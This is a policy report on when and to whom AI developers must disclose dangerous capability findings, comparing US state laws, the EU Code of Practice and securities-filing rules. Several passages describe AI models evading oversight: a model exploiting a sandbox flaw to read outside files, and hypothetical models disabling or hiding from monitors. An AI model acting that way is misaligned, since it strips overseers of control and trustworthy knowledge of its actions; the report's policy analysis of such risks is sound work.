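# Mandatory disclosure of dangerous AI capability findings: deadlines, redaction and recipients

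## Dangerous capability findings and who needs to know about them

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test each new model for abilities that could help someone do severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. A dangerous capability finding is a test result showing, or failing to rule out, that a model can materially help cause such harm. Developers run most of these tests themselves and largely decide what to publish. A mandatory disclosure rule limits that discretion by setting when they must report a finding, who receives the report, what form it takes and what they may withhold.

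A case from the summer of 2026 illustrates what such a rule would cover. In a notice dated August 7, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and kept testing. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the critical level. Two days later it released the model with the stronger protections described in its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI gave transparency as its reason for the August notice and mentioned no legal duty.

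### How a finding arises

Testing starts from a threat model, a description of who might misuse the AI and what they would need from it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, people with a basic technical background get significant help from the model with a known type of weapon. In the second, a well-resourced team uses the model in place of the rare specialist the team would otherwise need to develop a new type. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as able to give the help described in the first, but judged that it could not replace the specialist in the second.

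A hypothetical cyber evaluation illustrates the remaining steps. A developer worries that its model could let people with little training break into hospital networks. Its testers build twenty practice networks and, for each round, recruit a new group of volunteers who have taken one computing course. Before testing starts, the developer sets a threshold. If volunteers using the model get into ten of the twenty networks, the developer will hold back the release until it has better safeguards.

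| What the volunteers had | Networks entered, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A search engine and public tools | 2 |
| The model as the developer plans to release it | 3 |
| A version of the model without refusals | 7 |
| The version without refusals, plus better tools and repeated attempts | 9 |

The score of 3 networks looks reassuring only because the model refused most requests. Elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability, raised the score to 7 and then 9. Uplift is the help a model gives a misuser beyond what is already available. Volunteers without the model got into two networks, so the uplift in the final round was seven networks.

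Anthropic ran into the same problem when refusals lowered scores in its red-teaming (deliberate attempts by testers to make a model show harmful abilities or behaviour) and in some other tests, so it took several results from an earlier version without the usual safeguards. Removing refusals still does not show everything a model can do. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that testers can't be sure they have drawn out every ability, so a test result is a lower bound on the risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that models came close to one of the danger thresholds even when testers made little effort to draw out their abilities, and the evaluators thought that more effort might have shown the models to be past it.

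Outside testers are often less able than the developer to find dangerous capabilities. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they can often only send the model questions and read its answers, and that two organisations had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These limits make testers more likely to miss a dangerous ability (a false negative). Short access can also produce false positives, because testers have no time to re-run a surprising result.

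The next step is to compare the model's ability with a threshold, the level at which the developer has promised to act. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development as well. But few real thresholds are as precise as ten networks out of twenty. OpenAI's critical cyber threshold includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help, and someone has to decide what counts as "many" and "hardened". Astra scored 100% on one public benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the material had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from twenty recently disclosed flaws and also had experts probe the model. It based its conclusion on the benchmark, the new test and the experts' findings together.

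Other thresholds are even vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down one developer for promising to act on "material uplift" without giving a number for what is material. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complained that when the biology scores of Anthropic's newer model went up, Anthropic judged that they had not gone up enough, but readers could not tell what score would have been enough.

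Thresholds also differ in kind. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, note that OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the extra harm to expect from it, so one model could reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's. They propose expected harm as a common unit for misuse risks. For each route of attack,

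expected yearly harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. The harm AI adds is this product with AI minus the same product without it. A further multiplier allows for how the developer releases the model, since weights that anyone can download expose the world to more than a service with vetted users does.

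The invented test provides evidence only about P, which rises from 2 in 20 to 9 in 20. Suppose that real hospitals were as easy to enter as the practice networks, that criminals made 100 attempts a year, and that each success caused $1 million of harm. Expected harm would then rise from $10 million to $45 million a year. If the model also attracted new criminals and attempts rose to 400, expected harm would reach $180 million. The table gives no evidence on whether that would happen. Anterola and colleagues say that their own cyber figures are illustrative, and they found too little evidence to set any number for biology.

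The last step is to judge the result. An honest developer would report that it cannot rule the capability out, even though nine networks is one short of the invented threshold. With only twenty trials, nine successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 66% (a 95% confidence interval), if the practice networks are a fair sample. The score also rose every time the testers tried harder, and a determined criminal could try for months.

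Many actual findings are inconclusive. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where Anthropic had set 0.80 as the mark of notable ability. On another test it succeeded for only one pathogen out of ten, when even the "low concern" mark required all ten. Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model had passed the threshold for basic help, and applied the safeguards anyway. A year earlier, OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, without "definitive evidence". The outside evaluator METR (2026) was "uncertain" whether the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it "unlikely".

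A rule that covered only confirmed abilities would miss most of these cases and reward developers for stopping their tests early. But no test can prove that an ability is absent, so a duty to report every ability a developer has not ruled out would cover every model that nobody had tested thoroughly. The duty should require some positive evidence, such as OpenAI had when it said in August that preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule the capability out.

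### Findings, incidents and software vulnerabilities

A finding describes what a model can do, whether or not anyone has used it that way. An incident is an event that caused harm or nearly did. A software vulnerability is a fixable flaw in a product. News coverage often confuses the three, and OpenAI's September notice on Astra covered all of them. The finding was that Astra had reached the critical level. In the incident, which happened earlier and did not involve Astra, AI agents taking a cyber test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The vulnerabilities were two previously unknown software flaws that Astra discovered and used during testing, and OpenAI was reporting them to the software's maintainers.

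Vulnerabilities, incidents and capability findings each call for different work. Maintainers can patch a vulnerability, and the danger shrinks as users install the patch. After an incident, investigators establish what happened and the victim repairs the damage. A capability finding stays true for as long as the model exists, and safeguards limit who can use the capability but don't remove it. Other developers' models will probably have it eventually too.

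One event can need more than one label. While testing Mythos 5.1, an outside partner of Anthropic saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated this a low-severity incident. The event also exposed a flaw for the sandbox's maintainers to fix and provided a small piece of evidence about what the model can do. The label matters legally because California, New York and Illinois attach their short reporting deadlines to "critical safety incidents".

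### Who would use the information

Regulators would use a finding to decide whether a developer is keeping to its own safety framework and whether to press for stronger safeguards. They need the threshold, the result and the developer's reasoning, which are hard to work out from outside because companies often rely on private internal tests, as Anterola and colleagues observe. Government testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, would try to reproduce the result, so they also need access to the model, preferably a version that does not refuse requests, and an account of how the developer elicited the score.

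Defenders are the people who look after whatever is at risk. In the invented case, they are hospital network staff and the makers of the software that hospitals run. They can patch, watch for intruders and disconnect equipment that does not need to be online. They want to know what kind of target the model can attack and how long they have before others can do the same. The exact score is of little use to them. They may also need the model itself. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face first tried to fight off its attacker with a model from a leading US lab, but the model's guardrails on cyber work got in the response team's way, a problem that better warning would not have solved. Hugging Face then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

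Other developers would test their own models for the same ability. Each company's results matter to the others, because one company's safeguards achieve less if a competitor releases an equally capable model without them. Developers would need only a description of the test, not an account of how the model became so capable, which would help them catch up.

Legislators work more slowly and need to see trends, such as whether each generation of models passes thresholds sooner than the last. Bowen and colleagues found that published results were often too vague to inform policy. Members of the public can hold a company to its promises, or at least ask awkward questions, but would-be misusers can read anything the public can. The public was among the first to hear about Astra. OpenAI broke the news through Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and its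 own notice that day described testing with government agencies as still to come.

### The trade-off between usefulness and misuse

An early, detailed report gives defenders and overseers (anyone who checks a developer from outside) the best chance to act. It is also more likely to be wrong, and more useful to a misuser who obtains it. A late, vague report protects secrets but may be useless by the time it arrives.

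A report of a dangerous capability can be wrong. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, describes an experiment in which non-experts wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One group had only public tools, a second had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Plans written with the model sometimes earned ratings equal to expert instruction across fields, but the comparison between groups confirmed material uplift in only one of the four. A developer that reported based on those ratings alone would have raised alarms that the full study did not support. Defenders would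 have wasted effort and might have taken the next warning less seriously.

Detailed disclosure is dangerous because the information needed to check a finding can also help criminals. In the hypothetical evaluation, a testing institute most needs to know which tools and settings raised the score from 7 to 9, because it cannot check the result without them, but a criminal would want the same information. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with deep access learn ways around a model's safeguards that would help adversaries if they leaked, though they think secure document systems, confidentiality agreements and limits on access can keep the risk manageable.

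Meta's public account of its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 is at the other extreme. Bowen and colleagues quote it in full, and it is a single sentence saying that the company had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Readers cannot tell whether Meta tested the model with or without safeguards, or how hard it tried. Late disclosure also does damage. METR recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on September 23, 2026, and they became public on November 9, after Anthropic had reviewed the text. By then METR had published a fuller assessment based on much more internal information, and it referred readers to that instead.

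A developer can disclose a finding early and give the details later, though. OpenAI's August notice on Astra named the threshold and the precautions but gave no scores. The company published some scores in September, when it was more certain. The early warning proved right, but this is only one case, and a company picked it. Even a notice with few details carries some risk, since thieves can learn from it which model is worth stealing. OpenAI tightened the protection of Astra's weights, the files that make up the model, as part of the same announcement.

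### Two precedents: securities filings and vulnerability embargoes

Governments created securities event reporting to deal with companies that withhold important news while insiders trade on it. In the United States, a listed company must publish a notice of certain events, in most cases within four business days. For a cyberattack, the deadline runs from the materiality determination, the company's decision that the event is important enough that investors must be told. AI developers present a similar problem, because the company knows something, has reasons to keep quiet, and judges for itself whether the news matters. But a securities notice goes to everybody at once, as fair trading requires, and this is a hazard when the news could help an attacker. Importance to investors is also the wrong test for AI findings. A model that can break into hospitals may cost its developer's shareholders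 nothing, and some may take it as a sign of a strong product.

Vulnerability embargoes come from software security. A researcher who published a flaw at once would help attackers before a fix existed, but one who told only the maker might be ignored. Under an embargo, the researcher shares the flaw only with those who can act on it for an agreed period, and then publishes. Often a coordinator receives the report, passes it on and manages publication. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) adapts this to AI. Finders would report to a coordinator, who would inform defenders and give them as much time as possible before the public hears. This suits a dangerous capability finding better than a public filing does, but it is harder to decide when the embargo should end. A software flaw usually has one maker who can repair it, and the embargo can end once the repair is made. No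 single party can repair everyone's exposure to a model that is good at breaking into networks, so a coordinator holding such a finding has no obvious date on which to publish it.

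## What existing AI rules require when testing finds a dangerous capability

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and the EU has a code of practice, but none of them sets a deadline that starts when a test finds a dangerous capability. Their short deadlines, from 24 hours to 15 days, start after something has gone wrong. A finding usually reaches an overseer later, in a report the developer publishes when it releases the model or in a periodic summary of the risks of using the model inside the company.

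The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first and has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* then replaced its text with language close to California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, passed the state House 110 to 0, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

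### What the state laws count as a risk

The three laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such models and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties that could reveal a finding apply only to large frontier developers.

Those duties concern "catastrophic risk", which means that the model must be able to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape its developer's or user's control, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.

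Some dangerous capability findings fall outside this definition. The state laws treat a model's help to a person making a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk if the help is good enough and the likely harm is large enough, but they don't treat help to a human hacker that way. In the hypothetical hospital evaluation, people directed the attacks and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the developer could reasonably decide that the result was not a catastrophic risk.

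### Triggers, deadlines, recipients and redactions

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Permitted redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three states | Release of a new or substantially modified model | On or before release | The public | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws |
| All three states | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | A state office (see below) | No redaction clause, but the developer sends only a summary |
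| California | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | None stated |
| New York | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | None stated |
| Illinois | Facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | None stated |
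| All three states | Discovery that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police | None stated |
| EU Code | Placing a model on the market | By that date, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | The EU's AI Office | Only what national security law requires |
| EU Code | The company's approval of an updated report | 5 business days | The AI Office | Only what national security law requires |
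| EU Code | Awareness that the model was involved in a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Only what other EU law requires |
| EU Code | A need to publish in order to assess or reduce risk | No date | The public | Details that would weaken safeguards, sensitive commercial information |

### Why the short deadlines miss findings

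California defines a critical safety incident as any of four events, and New York and Illinois use the same list. Three involve actual harm: death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and death or injury from the developer losing control of a model.

The fourth event, which does not require a victim, occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Of the events in the definition, this one is closest to a capability finding, but the deception counts only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

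If a model switches off a monitor and hides the fact during a developer's test for deception, the incident rule does not require the developer to report it. But if the model does the same thing during ordinary programming work, the developer may have to report it to New York and Illinois within 72 hours.

One argument for the exclusion is that a developer that had to file an incident report every time its testers provoked bad behaviour would have a reason to provoke it less often. The exclusion is also narrower than it may look. If a model deceived its developer during a test of its biology knowledge, the developer could not easily argue that the test was "designed to elicit" deception.

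The sandbox escape during testing of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is a more debatable case. The outcome depends on whether exploiting a flaw in the sandbox is a deceptive technique, whether an outside partner's test counts as an evaluation designed to elicit that technique, and whether the episode showed materially greater catastrophic risk. Anthropic makes the first judgement on the last question, and it would probably answer no because it rated the event as low severity.

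A finding alone doesn't trigger the 24-hour deadline either, because that deadline applies only when a developer discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk to life. Even if thieves copied the weights of a model that had just passed its developer's highest danger threshold, no state deadline would start, on the natural reading of "critical safety incident", until death, injury or catastrophic harm followed.

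California's act defines an incident with a closed list of four events, so a court would have to add a fifth to cover findings. Someone could still argue for that broader reading, because the legislature's stated purpose is wider than the list. It wrote that incident reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge", and it told courts to interpret the act liberally.

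During negotiations over New York's RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed giving companies 15 days to report an incident, as California does, and requiring a report only once the incident had definitely occurred. Legislative leaders got the deadline cut to 72 hours and the duty extended to incidents that a company reasonably believes have occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Companies in New York therefore have less time to investigate before reporting.

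### The report at release

In all three states, a large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. These reports are the main way findings become public. Each must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps the developer took to follow its safety framework. A system card that contains these items is enough.

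Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use. A limited release to a few chosen customers therefore triggers the duty, but giving outside testers access does not, and neither does using the model inside the company for months. SB 53 was the only one of the three laws in force for Astra. It required OpenAI to publish its summary by Astra's release on September 3, 2026, which was 27 days after the company's voluntary notice.

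The laws require summaries but set no minimum level of detail, so they may not rule out one as thin as Meta's single sentence on Llama 3.1. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a vague sentence can be true. Illinois will require the summaries in a machine-readable format, which makes them easier to compare but doesn't make them longer.

A developer below the $500 million revenue line has to publish even less. It must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it can leave out its risk assessments. This matters because a company can train a very capable model before it earns much money.

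The report is due when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. If testers find a dangerous ability in an unchanged model after release, because they tried harder or used better tools, none of the three laws expressly requires a new report. Such late findings are plausible, since better elicitation raised the scores in the hospital evaluation.

A developer that redacts a published report must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must also keep the full text for five years.

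### The summary of risk from internal use

Large developers must also send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. They are due every three months by default. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule in California by notifying the state in writing, but New York and Illinois must agree to the change.

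This is the only state duty that could bring a finding to the government before release, but it may not mention the finding. The summary concerns risk from *internal use*. Suppose that a model can break into well-defended networks on its own, and that only a small team of vetted staff can run it. Its developer might honestly judge the risk from internal use to be low and say little about what the model could do in other hands. The duty also covers only assessments that the developer has actually made. A large developer does have to explain in its published framework how it assesses the risk from internal use, and it must follow that framework, so it cannot simply skip the work. (Illinois does not require its own framework until 2028, but a company that operates in California needs one already.)

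The states also differ in what they can do with a summary. All three must restrict access to it, and none will release it under public records laws. New York expressly lets its office pass summaries to other government bodies. The equivalent clauses in California and Illinois cover incident reports, and California's also covers employees' reports, but neither mentions the summaries. New York therefore has the clearest legal route for sending an early warning about a cyber capability from a state office to a federal agency.

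New York could also close the gap without a new law. Its office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The act's non-exhaustive examples include information after an incident and plans for sharing information. A rule requiring developers to report a finding within days seems to fit, although a developer might challenge it as going beyond what the legislature intended.

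### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's rules come closer to covering findings. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, set out in July 2025 how a company can meet its duties under the AI Act for models that pose "systemic risk". Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must comply with the Act in some other way. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Act as adopted in 2024 allowed the European Commission to fine their providers from August 2, 2026.

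The Code defines cyber risk more broadly than the American states do. It covers models that significantly lower the barriers for attackers, so a finding like the one in the hospital evaluation would be relevant even though people carried out the attacks.

By the time a signatory places a model on the market, it must give the AI Office a Model Report describing its risk assessment and safeguards. The signatory may remove information from the report only where national security law requires the removal. It can take up to 15 more business days if the Office believes it is acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the signatory considers the risks acceptable and describe any material changes in the wider risk landscape.

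Before that date the AI Office may learn very little. Signatories must assess risk throughout development, with lighter tests at set points, but they do not have to submit each result. The Office does receive the company's safety framework, unredacted, within five business days of the company approving it. The framework must estimate when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached so far, so the Office might learn in January that a company expects to reach a higher tier in the spring. A surprising test result could also force the company to revise the framework. In either case the Office receives a forecast or a new procedure, but it may still not see the test result itself.

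The Code handles findings made after release better than the state laws do. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include new capabilities, a near miss, and better testing methods that suggest the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. The signatory should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and then has five business days after confirming it to share it.

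That last deadline starts when the updated report is "confirmed", which means that the company has given its own internal approvals. Suppose testers find a new ability on October 4, 2027, and managers approve the updated report on Friday, November 12. The AI Office must have it by Friday, November 19, which is 46 days after the finding. If the managers took until December, the deadline would be later too, and the Office could object only that they had not acted within a reasonable time. The most capable models on the market also need an updated report at least every six months. A company can skip this update if the model's capabilities have not changed, and it might claim that they haven't when testers discover an ability the model already had.

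Deadlines for reporting incidents are firmer, but none applies to a test result that has led to no harm. Samwald and colleagues give signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The five-day category includes the theft of model weights, so a theft that might fall outside the American definition would still have to be reported to the AI Office. The company must then report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

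Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary gives high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard, along with sensitive commercial information. The measure sets no deadline for publication.

### The federal government

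In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies that planned to train a model with far more computing power than GPT-4 to notify the federal government before they started, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* explained at the time. They also had to share their red-teaming results, whether or not anything had gone wrong. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal law has replaced the duty to share test results.

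An executive order of June 2026 called instead for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. This access lets officials look for dangerous abilities themselves, but it does not require developers to report the ones they have already found. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that a licensing system exists in practice. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot check what participating developers tell the government about a finding,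 how quickly they report it, or which agencies learn of it.

The other federal arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on September 29, 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as the signatories and describes "super intelligence" as the president's preferred term for AI in general. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Washington was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

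The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what the companies have now promised. By December 31, 2026, each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. None of these five commitments includes reporting a finding to the government. The auditors may well make findings, but the companies have set no deadline for the audits to finish.

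### One finding, from March to September 2027

A hypothetical case shows how the dates fit together. On Monday, March 1, 2027, a large developer's testers conclude that its new model can break into well-defended networks without human help and could plausibly cause more than $1 billion of damage. The finding therefore meets the states' definition of catastrophic risk. The company starts using the model internally under tight restrictions and releases it in the United States and the EU on September 1. It has signed the EU Code and sends summaries to the states every three months, most recently a few hours before the finding.

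| Overseer | Latest date | Days after the finding | What it hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | June 1 | 92 | A confidential summary of the risk from internal use, which may not describe the capability |
| New York's office | June 1 | 92 | The same, with power to pass it on |
| Illinois's emergency management agency | June 1 | 92 | The same |
| Legislators, attorneys general and the public | September 1 | 184 | A summary of the risk assessments and their results, with redactions |
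| EU AI Office | September 1, or September 22 for the full report if it allows a delay | 184 or 205 | An almost unredacted Model Report, after an interim report if there is a delay |
| Federal agencies | None | – | Nothing, unless the developer takes part in the voluntary framework or tells them anyway |

The June dates are the least certain. If the company normally reported at the end of March, the states would receive the summary 30 days after the finding. If it had told California that it would report every six months, and that schedule counted as reasonable, the California date would move to September 1. In any case, the company might say in the June summary only that a few vetted employees use the model, that it has tightened its security, and that it considers the risk from internal use low, all of which could be true.

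A developer in the federal voluntary framework might give the government access from August 2, the earliest date allowed under the framework's limit of 30 days before release, but the framework does not require access on that date. In Illinois, yearly independent audits do not begin until 2028, so an auditor there would review the March finding long after everyone else.

Now suppose that on May 10, during routine work, the model hides its actions from the company's monitoring system, and that this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the company realizes this the same day, it must report the incident to New York and Illinois by May 13 and to California by May 25. The states would then learn about the deception before they learned that the model could break into networks. If testers had deliberately elicited the same deception in an evaluation on March 1, the incident rules would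 not have required a report.

If the company decided in August that the model was too dangerous to sell, neither the transparency report nor the Model Report would fall due, because there would be no release to report on. The state summaries would continue for as long as the company kept using the model and assessing the risk. People who defend computer networks are not in the table because none of these rules requires the developer to tell them about a finding directly. They could read the public report on September 1, but so could anyone who wanted to attack them.

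## Choosing the trigger and the first deadline: evidence from securities filings

A deadline for reporting a test result needs a trigger, the event that starts it, and companies will argue about when that event happened. US securities law has a long record of such arguments. Listed companies report important events on Form 8-K, a short public notice filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of these notices have been due within four business days since 2004, and the SEC extended that limit to serious cyberattacks in December 2023. Companies mostly meet the deadline when the event has an obvious date, such as a director's resignation. After a cyberattack, the company first has to decide whether the attack matters, which can take weeks, and the four days begin only after that decision.

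### How the cyber rule works

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a company to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that the incident is material. In its final rule, the SEC (2023) explains that materiality depends on how a reasonable investor would see the impact. Financial losses count, and damage to the company's reputation or the prospect of lawsuits can too.

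The notice describes the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact. It can leave out technical details that would hinder the company's response. If the company does not yet know some of the required information, it must say so and file an amendment within four business days of finding out, as the National Law Review explains.

To stop companies from putting off the determination indefinitely, the SEC requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay" after they discover the incident. It had first proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable", but commenters feared this would push companies to reach conclusions before they had the facts. The final rule gives examples of unreasonable delay. A company that knows attackers have reached its most important systems cannot wait for a complete investigation. A board committee cannot postpone its meeting beyond the time it normally takes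 to gather. A company also cannot extend its internal deadlines for judging severity to put off a decision about an attack already under way.

The SEC also considered and rejected two simpler designs. The first was a numerical trigger, such as a set financial loss, which it rejected because some serious harm, including harm to reputation, is hard to quantify. The second would have let companies report attacks in their regular quarterly and annual filings. A company that judged an attack material at the start of a quarter would then have reported it at about the same time as one that did so at the end. The quarterly summaries in the US state AI laws have the same defect.

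### The part of the delay that the deadline misses

The total delay under Item 1.05 has two parts:

total delay = (discovery to determination) + (determination to filing)

The four-day limit applies only to the second part. Suppose a company discovers an attack on Monday, March 1, 2027, and always files on the last permitted day.

| Company decides the attack is material | Filing due | Days from discovery to filing |
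|---|---|---|
| March 1 | March 5 | 4 |
| March 15 | March 19 | 18 |
| April 23 | April 29 | 59 |
| June 28 | July 2 | 123 |

Halving the limit to two business days would make disclosure two days earlier in every row. The SEC could object that the June decision was unreasonably late, but it would have to show that the company knew enough to decide sooner.

The figures usually quoted for delays before the SEC's rule come from Audit Analytics' *Trends in Cybersecurity Report* (2022), which covers 188 breaches that public companies disclosed in 2021. The SEC cited its findings that companies took an average of 42 days to discover a breach and another 80 days (median 56) to disclose it. Cooley PubCo (2022), a law firm's blog, adds that the longest delay was about eight months and the median a year earlier was about 31 days.

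These figures don't measure how long companies stalled. The SEC acknowledged that they omit when each company decided its breach was material, and some of the 56 days surely went to honest investigation. Many of the disclosures were also made outside securities filings, since Audit Analytics found only 43% of the 2021 incidents in an SEC filing. *Cybersecurity Breach Disclosure Benchmarking & Trends* (Morrison, 2023) reports that 34% of 125 breaches in 2022 were first disclosed in SEC filings, and that only about half of those filings were prompt notices such as Form 8-K. Still, four business days is at most six calendar days when no holiday intervenes, so if the median stayed at 56 days, the deadline would govern only about a tenth of that time.

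### What companies filed

Some of the first notices under Item 1.05 were vague or wrong. In January 2024, Microsoft reported that a state-backed group had broken into its corporate email. It said the attack had not materially affected operations and that it had not yet decided whether a financial impact was likely. In March it amended the notice because the attackers had used what they stole to get into some of its source code. In February 2024, UnitedHealth reported that it suspected a nation-state of attacking its subsidiary Change Healthcare. The attackers turned out to be a criminal ransomware gang that had taken data on about 190 million people. Both companies were right to warn that something serious had happened, even though they knew little else.

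Both had also used the mandatory item before deciding that the incident was material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who headed the SEC division that oversees company filings, asked companies to keep Item 1.05 for attacks they had judged material. They could report others under Item 8.01, a voluntary heading for "other events", but would have to file again under Item 1.05 if they later judged the attack material. Gerding worried that investors could not otherwise tell serious attacks from minor ones. Many companies then turned to Item 8.01, which has no deadline. The number of Item 1.05 filings is therefore a poor guide to the number of serious attacks. A company that has published a voluntary notice may also feel less pressure to decide whether the attack was material.

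In its best-known cyber disclosure cases, the SEC pursued companies for misleading statements rather than late decisions. In October 2024, four companies agreed to pay about $7 million in total for playing down breaches linked to Russian spies' 2020 compromise of SolarWinds, a network software maker. Unisys, which had described cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of actual break-ins, agreed to pay the most, $4 million. These statements predated Item 1.05.

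The SEC also sued SolarWinds. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about the Form 8-K that SolarWinds had filed two days after learning of the attack. The judge thought those claims relied on hindsight. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. The ruling should reassure companies that report early and honestly with incomplete facts, though companies that take too long to decide whether to report have had less to fear so far.

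### Do shorter deadlines work?

Before August 2004, companies had between five and fifteen days to file a Form 8-K, depending on the event. The SEC proposed shortening this to two business days, but settled on four after many of the 85 comment letters objected that two was too short. *The New Form 8-K Disclosures* (Lerman and Livnat, 2008) compared event dates with filing dates for about 125,000 notices from 2005 and 2006, and found that nearly 95% were on time. Deadlines were longer in 1993, but Carter and Soo found that a quarter of the 5,736 notices they sampled from that year were late, and that bad news was filed later than good news.

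The shorter deadline doesn't explain all of the improvement, because between the two samples companies had moved to electronic filing and Congress had tightened corporate disclosure law after a run of accounting scandals. But the change does show that thousands of companies could prepare a public notice in four business days. Nearly a third of the mandatory notices arrived on the last permitted day, which suggests that many companies would have taken longer if allowed.

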